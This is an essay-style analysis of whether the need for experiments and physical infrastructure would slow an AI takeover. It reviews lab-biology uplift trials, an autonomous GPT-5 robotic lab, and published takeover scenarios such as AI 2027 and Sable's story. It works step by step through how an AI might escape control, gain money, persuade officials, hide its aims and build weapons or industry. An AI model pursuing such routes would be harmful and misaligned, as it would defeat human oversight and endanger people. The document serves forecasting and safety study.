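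MIRI's example of researchers removing a bottleneck is the Human Genome Project, which scientists expected to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. They finished it two years early and $300 million under budget, after mapping most of the genome in the last two years with better equipment. The example shows that people can shorten L a great deal during a project, but it is weak evidence about the total time, since the project still took 13 years.

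### Space probes and Einstein

MIRI also contrasts software with space probes. Programmers release code that doesn't quite work and fix it later, because a test costs them almost nothing. Engineers can't do this with a probe on its way to Saturn, so they plan much more carefully, fit in as many experiments as possible, and include equipment they can control from Earth to test new ideas.

People run a lot of software tests partly because testing takes less effort than thinking, so they run more tests today than they need. If AI cuts the effort of thinking by a factor of a hundred, it makes sense to plan every experiment as carefully as a space mission. Laboratory scientists who now try things to see what happens may have a lot of room to improve.

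But a space probe resembles a chip more than a molecular machine. Its designers know the relevant physics well and prefer parts that have already worked in space. They also test the probe on the ground for months, in vacuum chambers and on vibration tables. Careful thought replaces test flights only after many cheaper physical tests, and probes still sometimes fail.

The reply ends with general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. By MIRI's count, astronomers took eight years to test it on new data, which they did in 1919 by photographing stars near the Sun during an eclipse and measuring how far the Sun had bent their light. MIRI says the wait hardly mattered, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's couldn't. Scientists gave this less weight because they already knew about the oddity, a precaution MIRI thinks a better reasoner wouldn't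 need. MIRI adds that a faster civilisation could have found quicker tests, such as looking for the effects of black holes or comparing clocks on satellites.

The eight years apparently start in 1911, when Einstein predicted only half the correct bending of light. Astronomers planned to check this during an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War stopped them. Einstein corrected the figure in 1915 by completing the theory, without a new measurement, which partly supports MIRI's argument. But even Einstein had at first been wrong by a factor of two, and anyone who had built a machine that depended on the 1911 figure would have had to rebuild it.

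In such cases, MIRI advises building something that works either way. It cites the first navigation satellites, whose makers designed them to work whether or not Einstein was right about relativity. One satellite launched in 1977 carried a relativity correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They measured its clock for about three weeks, found that it ran fast by almost exactly the predicted amount, and switched the correction on.

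Einstein is a weaker precedent for molecular machines, because he was looking for a law, and a simple law can follow from a few observations. The designer of a molecular machine already has the law and needs to work out what it implies for one complicated arrangement of atoms. This can be difficult even when the equations are known. Physicists have had the equations of general relativity since 1915 but couldn't simulate two black holes merging until 2005.

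### Designs that tolerate ignorance

Defenders of the one-shot scenario also reply that a good design doesn't need an exact simulation, an argument Drexler makes in *Radical Abundance*. Engineers built bridges long before they could calculate the stresses, by making them stronger than necessary. Plumbing works even though nobody can predict the swirls of water inside a pipe. An AI could similarly avoid parts whose behaviour it couldn't predict, include several versions of those it was unsure about, and have the machine test them.

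Transistors on the same chip differ slightly, and engineers can't predict the exact voltage each one will produce. They don't need to, because each circuit treats any low voltage as 0 and any high voltage as 1, then passes on a clean signal. Small errors disappear at every step instead of adding up, so billions of imperfect transistors can work together.

The history of the transistor also shows what it takes to find a tolerant part. Julius Lilienfeld applied for patents on a transistor controlled by an electric field in the mid-1920s. William Shockley's group at Bell Labs tried to make one in 1945, but it didn't work. The following year, John Bardeen explained that electrons trapped at the semiconductor's surface were blocking the field. Engineers at Bell Labs made a practical version around 1960, after learning to grow a clean layer of oxide on silicon. Lilienfeld's principle was right,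 but a detail he hadn't foreseen kept it from being useful for over 30 years. A superintelligence might have predicted the trapped electrons, but only if it had first suspected that the surface mattered.

Once engineers have a reliable part, such as the transistor, they can combine it in many ways with few further tests. Finding such a part may take many experiments, and researchers working on molecular machines are still looking for one.

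Trying several designs at once helps only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose a plan has five stages, each with an even chance of working first time. The plan succeeds about 3% of the time. Twenty such plans, if independent, would have a 47% chance of at least one success. But if all 20 rely on the same approximation, and it is wrong about how surfaces behave, they will probably all fail.

### How many experiments would be left?

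A one-shot plan works only if r is about as large as the number of experiments people would need. For illustration, suppose human scientists would need 200 experiments to make a molecular factory, one after another, each taking two weeks.

| r | Experiments left | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 7.7 years |
| 10 | 20 | 9 months |
| 200 | 1 | 2 weeks |

The evidence from quantum simulation strongly supports sceptics of the one-shot plan, who only have to show that the last row is unrealistic. It is much weaker evidence against the middle row. If Anyone Builds It claims only that the need for experiments is a much weaker limit than people expect, not that an AI could skip them all, and nine months would still be alarmingly fast.

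An AI that still needs 20 experiments after simulation also needs a laboratory, supplies and probably staff, and each gives people a chance to notice what it is doing. With a working molecular factory, it could run later experiments much faster and with less help, but it would have to run the first ones with ordinary equipment.

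## Laboratory biology

Even after the best possible simulation, the designer of a molecular machine would have to finish the work in a laboratory. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps with laboratory work, both by giving it to people doing experiments and by connecting it to robots.

In the argument about takeover, biology is the standard example of a slow step. Many tests take days or weeks, and two dishes that should be identical often give different results. If missing information is the main limit, AI should be much better at helping people answer biology questions on a computer than at helping them do the lab work. Two studies of beginners using AI models from around mid-2025 seem at first to show this.

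### Beginners at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. The trial grew out of concern that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons, which also appear in some takeover scenarios.

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

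The three core tasks were to grow human cells, join pieces of DNA into a given design (molecular cloning), and produce a harmless virus of a kind that doctors use in gene therapy. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, and their list of available materials included useless ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

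Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show much about AI's effect. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. The 95% confidence interval ranges from a success rate with AI about a quarter of the rate without it to one 2.6 times as high.

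The organisers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes only that AI probably didn't have a large effect.

Results on the individual tasks were more favorable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no benefit.

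Most forecasters had expected AI to help more. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecasts for completing all three tasks were 27% with AI and 12% without.

| Group | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) | 8% | 16% |
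| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists know laboratory work best, but their forecasts were the furthest off. They overestimated the beginners without AI as well, so they apparently expected inexperience to stop far fewer people than it did. With only 17 virologists, though, the gap between them and the other forecasters could be due to chance.

### Beginners at a computer

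Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 beginners on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. None of the problems involved handling cells or chemicals. They describe participants with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with AI, a little more than a threefold increase.

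On three of the four question sets that experts had also attempted, the beginners with AI did better than the experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so the comparison may favor the beginners. The models alone often did better than the beginners who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49%, compared with 25% for beginners using them.

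| | Laboratory trial | Computer study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Length | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Success means | Samples that pass for all three core tasks | A correct answer |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% |

The studies in the last two rows, whose results differ sharply, measured different things. In the laboratory study, a participant had to complete all three tasks to count as a success, whereas each problem in the computer study counted separately. Participants at a computer could also copy the model's answer, and would often have scored better if they had, while those at the bench had to carry out the advice.

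AI did not help with one of the eight problem sets, a long design task. Participants with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect this is because they gave everyone the published paper that the task was based on. If so, much of AI's advantage on the other problem sets may have come from finding and explaining already published facts.

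The laboratory trial also tested how well people used AI. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. One of the people who ran the trial wrote in a post for METR that such trials may therefore underestimate what the models could do for somebody who had learned to use them well.

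### The wrong pieces of DNA

Some commentators took the laboratory trial as evidence that tacit knowledge matters, meaning the know-how that people usually gain from practice rather than reading. An earlier pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), tested whether an AI system could pass on this kind of skill, but it was too small to settle the question.

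Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND published a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to work out which of 17 DNA pieces would make each of two target designs. The organisers supplied the full sequences of all the pieces and both targets, so this was a computational problem. Each target needed two pieces, and there are only 136 possible pairs, so a program could check them all almost instantly.

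The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but the notebooks show that many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. Because only 12 of the 56 went on to make both designs, the original count made it look as though most had failed at the bench.

| Outcome for the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested any materials for this task | 17 |
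| Used the wrong pieces in their last attempt | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but didn't succeed in the laboratory | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The success rate would have been 21% on the original count.

If better advice had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have finished the cloning task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been more careful or more capable. But it suggests that bad advice contributed about as much to the failures as poor lab technique did.

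Many of these mistakes came from the models. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones.

The results for the separate tasks fit this explanation better than the one about tacit knowledge. AI seems to have helped most with growing cells, which depends heavily on practical skills such as keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Cloning, which involves the most work that a computer could do, was the only one of the trial's five tasks (three core and two simpler) in which the AI group had a lower success rate.

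Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial might find a larger benefit. The forecasters had predicted that only 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, but they did so before this reanalysis.

Old results about AI often stop being true. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 widely cited experiments on language models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared in newer models and another 34% had weakened. Those experiments are much easier to repeat than a laboratory trial, which needs people, cells and weeks of work. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out during it.

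### Which facts were missing?

The reanalysis weakens the trial as evidence that laboratory work is limited by missing information. At least 31 of the 65 people who failed at cloning had a plan that couldn't work. Their files contained everything they needed for a good plan, so a better reasoner could have corrected those plans without running any experiments.

That reading would have another problem even if every plan had been right. All the tasks were procedures that experienced biologists carry out routinely. The participants lacked knowledge that other people already had, and some of it was available in videos. Kevin Kelly's objection to "thinkism" concerned facts that nobody knows, such as why cells age. No participant had to discover a fact of that kind, so the trial provides very little evidence about how many experiments a discovery would need.

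Some facts still could not be known in advance. For example, a participant had to look at the cells in a particular dish to know whether they were healthy that morning, and perhaps show the AI a photograph. Such facts are easy to observe, but an AI with no physical access to the lab depends on someone to collect them.

The trial also provides some evidence about r, the factor by which better thinking reduces the number of tests. People with AI needed fewer attempts to grow cells successfully, and did so about six days earlier on a measure that also counts people who never succeeded. Better advice thus saved some tests, but it couldn't make the cells in any one attempt grow faster.

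An AI attempting a takeover could hire experienced technicians or have robots run its experiments instead of relying on untrained students, so beginners' clumsiness is weak evidence of how long such a plan would take.

### GPT-5 and the robots

OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a molecular cloning procedure 79 times more efficient. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 a much larger problem and access to a robotic laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

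The goal was to make proteins more cheaply without living cells. Biologists can break open bacteria, collect the machinery that makes proteins, and mix it with DNA and other chemicals. The ingredients affect one another, so the best mixture is hard to predict.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 write a batch of recipes each round. A program rejected any that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots made four tiny samples of each remaining recipe, usually left them for about 20 hours, and measured how much protein each contained. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next round.

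OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the system tried more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best mixture made the test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

This is a real improvement, but it doesn't show how much GPT-5 contributed. The biggest gain came in the fourth round, just after the researchers gave the model internet access, tools for analysing data and the paper with the best published recipe. They also improved two main ingredients, the DNA and the bacterial extract. The $698 comes from the other team's published figures, so some of the difference could come from the laboratories rather than the recipes. Smith and colleagues also don't compare GPT-5 with another search method using the same robots.

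Before GPT-5 saw the other team's paper, it suggested several of the ingredients that had made that team's recipe cheap. It could work these out from what biologists already knew, but finding the right amounts took thousands of tests. The model later offered explanations for why the best mixtures worked, which Smith and colleagues consider plausible but still in need of testing.

Of the 480 plates of samples that the robots ran in the six rounds, only two had basic design faults. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, so every sample contained only two sugars. The checking program tested whether the robots could make a mixture, but not whether the mixture would produce any protein.

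OpenAI had chosen a problem where success was unusually easy to check, because the test protein glows green and a machine can measure the amount by its brightness. The result may not carry over to other proteins. When the researchers tried one of the new mixtures on 12 others, they detected nine, and only six were plentiful enough to show up in a standard, less sensitive test.

### Many tests at once, but one round at a time

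Testing one mixture takes 20 hours, so testing 36,000 one after another would take about 82 years. The robots tested thousands in each round, so the project took six months. Automation speeds up biology mainly by running many tests at once.

Running extra tests can reduce waiting. For example, a biologist might want to find the smallest of 1,000 possible amounts of a nutrient that will keep some cells alive, when each test takes two weeks and every larger amount also works. Testing the middle amount and repeating with the half that contains the answer, as in the search for a faulty program change, uses the fewest tests. But a laboratory that can test several amounts at once can finish sooner, even though it runs more tests in total.

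| Tests in each round | Rounds | Total tests | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 20 weeks |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 6 weeks |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 4 weeks |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 2 weeks |

The fastest method uses about 100 times as many tests as the method that needs the fewest. Robots make it practical to run that many tests, but they can't shorten the wait to less than two weeks, because the cells need that long to respond.

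Running experiments in parallel doesn't save time when one experiment needs the product of another. In Active Site's trial, participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to make a virus. A single human cell that divides once a day takes 20 days to become about a million cells, no matter how many robots the lab has.

In the GPT-5 project, though, most of the delay was unrelated to biology. Six rounds of 20 hours add up to five days, less than 3% of the six months. The samples had to take turns on machines that were also used for other work. People prepared the chemicals, loaded and unloaded the robots, and bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed. When samples of the same mixture gave very different results in the first round, staff changed some of the solutions so that the robots could measure them more accurately.

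The last three rounds took only two months in total, or about 20 days each. A laboratory with more machines and better supplies could presumably get much closer to one day. So much of the long wait for each test (L in the earlier model) could have been avoided. Kelly was right that cells and chemicals have their own pace, but that pace accounted for very little of the time in this project.

Replacing people with robots could make a secret project harder to notice, but OpenAI says laboratory work still involves practical details that need experienced operators. Someone also has to supply the chemicals. Smith and colleagues point out that with so many tests, chemicals and disposable equipment cost more than staff.

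### Choosing the next experiment

If robots can carry out the experiments, progress depends more on how well an AI understands the results and decides which experiment to run next. Several tests from 2026 measure these skills.

BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI released in November, covers the first skill. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes 100 routine tasks in which an agent must interpret raw data, including unclear images and failed experiments. According to the Chinese technology outlet DeepTech, the tasks come from real experiments at Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. Published papers tend to show the clearest images, so a model that learned from papers may struggle with ordinary ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol but that models still fall short in some areas.

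*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) also tests the second skill, using 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. Each task stops at a point where the laboratory had to make a decision. The agent receives the records up to then and has to reach its own conclusions, which the researchers score against criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. Across all five agents, the pass rate was 47% for criteria about identifying something and 21% for criteria about choosing or ranking options. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

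In one task, a drug killed cells and also switched on a stress signal inside them. The laboratory wanted to know whether the signal caused the deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment that could answer this but ranked it second. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to rank first whichever experiment could distinguish causation from correlation, its score rose from 20% to 75%. They tried similar one-sentence hints on four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, and the model got all of them right.

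The agent had the same records whether or not it got the hint, so without the hint it had enough information about the cells but failed to use it. Choosing experiments therefore looks like a reasoning problem that better models might solve quite soon. But whoever wrote the hints already knew the laboratory's decision, and knowing which question to ask is a large part of a scientist's skill.

The scoring also treats the laboratory's choices as correct, so an agent that proposed a better experiment would still lose marks. Other biologists with the same records might have chosen differently. Each agent attempted each task only once. Gamow Labs, the researchers' company, offers to produce data of this kind for AI developers, so it benefits if current models appear to need more of it.

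Poor ranking could matter less in a laboratory with enough robots to run both of the agent's proposed experiments at once. The laboratory would waste some materials but lose no time. This works less well when there are hundreds of plausible experiments or when each uses scarce samples.

An AI that could accurately predict an experiment's result might not need to run the experiment. OpenAI has a small test of this ability called Bio-Probe, which Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they hadn't made public, and the model has to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Bio-Probe comes closer than the other tests to measuring r, because the model can't have read the answers. But if each result concerns one hypothesis, random guessing would get at least 14 of the 21 right about 9% of the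 time, so only a very good or very bad score would mean much.

Turner also describes a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra runs several weeks of experiments in a simulated laboratory. The simulation can show whether the model keeps track of its samples and recovers from mistakes. But like Kelly's simulated cell, it can't reveal anything about biology that its makers didn't already know or assume.

### More ideas than tests

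If AI speeds up thinking more than testing, ideas will arrive faster than experiments can check them. Suppose a laboratory can test 10 hypotheses a month, and AI increases the number its staff think of from 10 to 15. After a year, the laboratory will have tested 120 hypotheses, the same number as without AI, and will have another 60 waiting. It gains only if those 120 are better than the ones it would have tested without AI, or if AI also frees its staff to run more tests.

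Some of the 60 ideas may be too weak to be worth testing. AI could also shrink the backlog by helping scientists reject bad ideas or run experiments more efficiently.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares biomedical research with mathematics, where AI systems can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions because checking each one takes almost no time or money. In biology and medicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. An AI that learns from such tests therefore gets much less feedback, and some of it is misleading.

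Fang and colleagues envisage AI continually comparing hypotheses with new results while scientists choose the experiments. That would suit the agents in LabBench, which were better at interpreting results than at deciding what to do next. The pace of research would also depend partly on the scientists making those choices.

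## Published takeover scenarios, step by step

In most published takeover scenarios, laboratory biology comes near the end, after AI systems have gained computing power, money and human helpers. Warnings about AI often mention only the final disaster, such as an unstoppable disease or a nuclear war, both examples in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). The argument about takeover concerns the order of the earlier steps, so testing it requires accounts that describe them.

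### Four scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed scenario. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 and ends the year with a superintelligence called Agent-5. The company doesn't know Agent-5's real goals, but officials come to rely on its advice, partly because they fear losing a race with China. In 2028 both countries set up special zones where AI directs human workers as they build factories, and by the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month. In mid-2030 a successor to the two countries' AIs kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and the robots keep working without people.

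In an alternative ending, OpenBrain slows down and a small group of people stays in control. The scenario's dates were tentative. When it came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the start of rapid self-improvement had already moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that takeover wouldn't require superintelligence. He estimates that training the first human-level AI would take so much computing power that the same chips could then run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, recruit human allies and set up an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment without being shut down.

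In a story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI called Sable escapes its makers' control, gets money and helpers online, and releases an engineered disease that causes cancer. People then build robots to replace lost workers and give AI more computing power to find treatments. Sable only later becomes intelligent enough to do without people.

In Yudkowsky's older nanotechnology example, an AI needs only some custom proteins and someone to mix them, because the resulting molecular machines do everything else.

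| Step | AI 2027 | Sable's story | Karnofsky | Nanotechnology example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Comes first and drives everything else | Mostly late | Provides more copies | Already finished |
| Intrusion | Useful | Essential early on | One of several methods | Not needed |
| Money | Governments and investors provide it | Earned or stolen | Earned by working and trading | A small amount |
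| Persuasion | Ordinary lobbying | Recruiting helpers | Recruiting allies | One helper |
| Force | Biological weapons and drones | An engineered disease | Weapons, robots or captured equipment | Molecular machines |
| Self-sustaining industry | Built before the attack | Built after the disease | Grows from the headquarters | The same molecular machines |

The nanotechnology plan looks short because one invention would serve as weapon, factory and workforce. If that invention took 20 rounds of experiments instead of one, the plan would start to resemble the other three.

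### Which steps would speed up first?

This table applies the four questions from the first section to each step, assuming that an AI became much more intelligent overnight but had the same chips, robots and laboratories as before.

| Step | What the AI can observe | Cost of a test | Clarity of the result | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Almost everything | From minutes to weeks of computing | Good for test scores, poor for open questions | Wasted computing |
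| Intrusion | Public code, but only parts of private networks | Usually seconds | Clear, apart from decoys | Alerted defenders |
| Money | Prices and job adverts, but not rivals' plans | Low | Clear for a payment, slow for trading | Lost money |
| Persuasion | What people say and write, but not what they think | Low for a message, high for a relationship | Often poor | Lost trust |
| Force | Little about how a new weapon would work in use | High | Clear only in use | Exposure and retaliation |
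| Industry | Single machines well, whole supply chains poorly | Weeks to years | Usually clear | Lost time and materials |

Finding flaws in public software would speed up first. OpenAI's search for flaws in the Linux kernel cost only about $1,280 per confirmed flaw, and its tests needed no outside information. Small AI experiments would speed up almost as quickly, but breaking into a particular organisation would still require private information about it.

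Large AI experiments would have to wait for chips. In a timeline on the AI 2027 website, AI research goes four times as fast once AI matches the best programmers, and 2,000 times as fast once it is superintelligent. Tom Davidson's formula for computing bottlenecks includes a parameter, ρ, for how easily research labor can substitute for computing power, with higher values meaning easier substitution. Under this formula, a 2,000-fold gain without extra chips is possible only if ρ is above about −0.09, which is in the optimistic half of his preferred range.

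How quickly an AI can learn whether its way of making money works depends on the method. If it writes software for customers, it finds out within days or weeks whether they will pay. Trading could bring in more, but luck can hide a trader's skill for years. If a strategy's average yearly profit equals the standard deviation of its yearly results, it takes four years for the average to reach twice its standard error, the usual minimum for ruling out luck. The wait falls with the square of the ratio of average profit to standard deviation, so a strategy with four times that ratio passes the same test in three months.

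Better thinking would therefore shorten the wait and raise the profit. But large trades move prices against the trader, and testing a strategy on old prices is much less reliable than trading with it, because a strategy that fits past prices may fail next month.

Weapon and factory production would speed up last. An AI might design weapons and factories quickly, but people or machines would have to build them. Nobody can fully test a weapon meant to defeat the whole world without using it, and people who noticed a partial test would have time to prepare.

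### People are hard to read

Persuasion is limited by missing information, even when it is done digitally. An AI can write a million messages in minutes, but it can't see what anybody thinks. A person who seems to agree may do nothing, or may have decided to report the conversation.

An AI can experiment on a large audience to learn which messages work. To tell fairly reliably whether a new message raises the response rate from 2% to 3%, it would have to send each version to about 3,800 people, which any big advertiser can do. But nobody can try two versions of the same first meeting with a president or chief executive and compare the results. In AI 2027, people lose their best chance to stop the AI in a committee vote of 6 to 4, so the outcome depends on a few individuals, and the AI has no copies of them to practise on.

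In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics extremely well. They don't claim that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything, and they think the plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist. The committee members already believe that the AI is probably safe, want the economic and military benefits, and worry about China.

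The plot depends on people wanting what the AI offers. This makes it more plausible, but it also means persuasion contributes less than it seems to. An AI that nobody wanted to deploy would have a much harder task.

Agent-5 also learns about the people it needs to persuade. It can read the company's emails and internal messages, and most of the officials with access to it talk with it for hours a day. Wide use of AI makes people easier to observe, but this takes months and depends on their choosing to use it. Greater intelligence would immediately improve the messages and plans, but much of the rest would still have to wait for meetings and elections.

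### Robots and factories in AI 2027

In the same scenario, the digital steps speed up far more than the physical ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare the robot build-up to the conversion of car factories to aircraft and tank production in the Second World War, and guess that a million superintelligences could manage such a conversion about five times faster. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run took about three years from the start of construction to reach a rate of one aircraft an hour. At five times the speed, that would have taken about seven months.

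In their scenario, economic growth speeds up about 30-fold. The world economy, which now doubles roughly every 20 years, would double in about seven and a half months. The gap between this and the 2,000-fold gain in AI research shows how much slower they expect the physical world to be, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because one describes total output and the other describes progress in a single field.

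They support their growth estimate with a calculation about Tesla's Shanghai factory. The factory makes about 750,000 two-ton cars a year, or 1.5 million tons, and probably weighs well under a million tons itself. So it produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, and robots might copy their own factories as quickly.

The weight comparison shows that moving and shaping enough material needn't take long. But a car factory buys many of its parts from suppliers, who depend on mines, steelworks and chip plants. Robots that had to copy this whole supply chain would be limited by whichever link took longest to build, and a leading chip plant currently takes years. Kokotajlo and colleagues partly allow for this by assuming that the robots rely on the human economy at first.

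In AI 2027, Agent-5 thinks about 200 times as fast as a person. The scenario calls December 2027 probably the last month when people could have kept control, and the AIs attack about two and a half years later, in mid-2030. In that time, each copy could have done about 500 years of thinking. If thought could easily replace factories, the AIs would have little need to wait so long.

However, Agent-5 chooses some of that wait. It might be able to launch a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still switch it off, and it cares more about certainty than speed. An AI in a hurry, perhaps because a rival was about to replace it, might accept a lower chance of success and act before it had any robots.

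### Fast, successful or sufficient?

These scenarios involve three claims that are easy to confuse: that a step speeds up early, that it succeeds, and that it is enough for a takeover. Measurements of how quickly AI finds software flaws are good evidence of speed, but much weaker evidence of whether an AI could get into a well-guarded network, and almost no evidence of whether it could rule a country afterwards.

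The October 2026 theft from Binance shows that a cyberattack can succeed without being enough for a takeover. The hackers stole billions of dollars, but the money gave them no control over any government. A takeover also has to last, and the victims of a cyberattack can disconnect their machines, change their passwords and rebuild.

| Step | Does it speed up early? | What success also depends on | What an AI would still lack |
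|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Yes, until computing runs short | Good judgment and enough chips | Power outside its computers |
| Intrusion | Yes, especially against weak targets | Private facts and the defenders' response | Control that lasts once people notice |
| Money | Partly | Customers, markets or banks that will deal with it | Anything that nobody will sell |
| Persuasion | Partly | Trust and people's existing wishes | Protection if people change their minds |
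| Force | The design work does | Laboratories, factories and little chance to practise | Machines to keep everything running |
| Industry | The design work does | Materials, energy and time | Protection while it is still small |

If a plan needs all six steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the plan works only about 26% of the time. Karnofsky expects AIs to combine several methods. With two independent methods for each step, each with an 80% chance of working, the plan works about 78% of the time. But methods that run in the same data centres aren't independent, because switching off the power stops them all.

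A step can also matter without being enough by itself. Better AI research may improve every later step, so an early speed-up there is more worrying than an equal speed-up in a field such as trading.

### What extinction would require

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, examined the physical side of these scenarios with an engineer and a mathematician. He describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it by considering nuclear weapons, disease and climate change.

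Some people would probably survive a nuclear war, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. The team thought disease could cause extinction, but only if the AI also reached the communities that would isolate themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough, though industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could be. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard, but not impossible, to bring about.

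The team identified four things that an AI would need, and thinks the attempt would fail if any of them were missing:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people.

Greater intelligence alone does not provide the second or the fourth. However well an AI understands chemistry, that knowledge does not give it access to a chemical plant, which has guards and staff. Surviving without people is probably the hardest, because data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs. In AI 2027, the AI attacks only after it has automated enough of the economy to survive by itself.

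Extinction is a stricter test than takeover, though. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer notes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Such a disease would fail his test of extinction, but so few survivors might be unable to stop an AI that already had robots and factories. An AI could also rule people without killing them and have them run the power stations. Sable's story is a little like this, since people stay alive and keep building what the AI needs.

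*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a related objection. It argues that loss of control would come first and make extinction easy later, because an AI in charge could order people to build whatever it lacked and would have billions of years to finish. This is a good reason not to treat the RAND result as a limit on takeover. But the objection assumes the AI has already gained control, which is the difficult part, and the RAND team didn't study how it might do that.

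The team also considered only threats that people already understand. This makes its conclusions easier to check but means they don't cover new technologies such as Yudkowsky's molecular machines.

### Can digital gains buy physical ones?

An AI that succeeded at the digital steps might not have to build anything itself, because it could pay people or use existing machines. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls AI's lack of a body the best possible objection to the idea that AI could take over, and then gives three answers. AI could take control of existing robots such as self-driving cars, it could speed up robotics, and it may not need a physical presence at all, since people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

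I think the last answer is the strongest. Self-driving cars can't repair a power station, and new kinds of robots need factories and tests. But companies routinely hire laboratories and manufacturers by email, and most of the workers don't need to know what the whole project is for.

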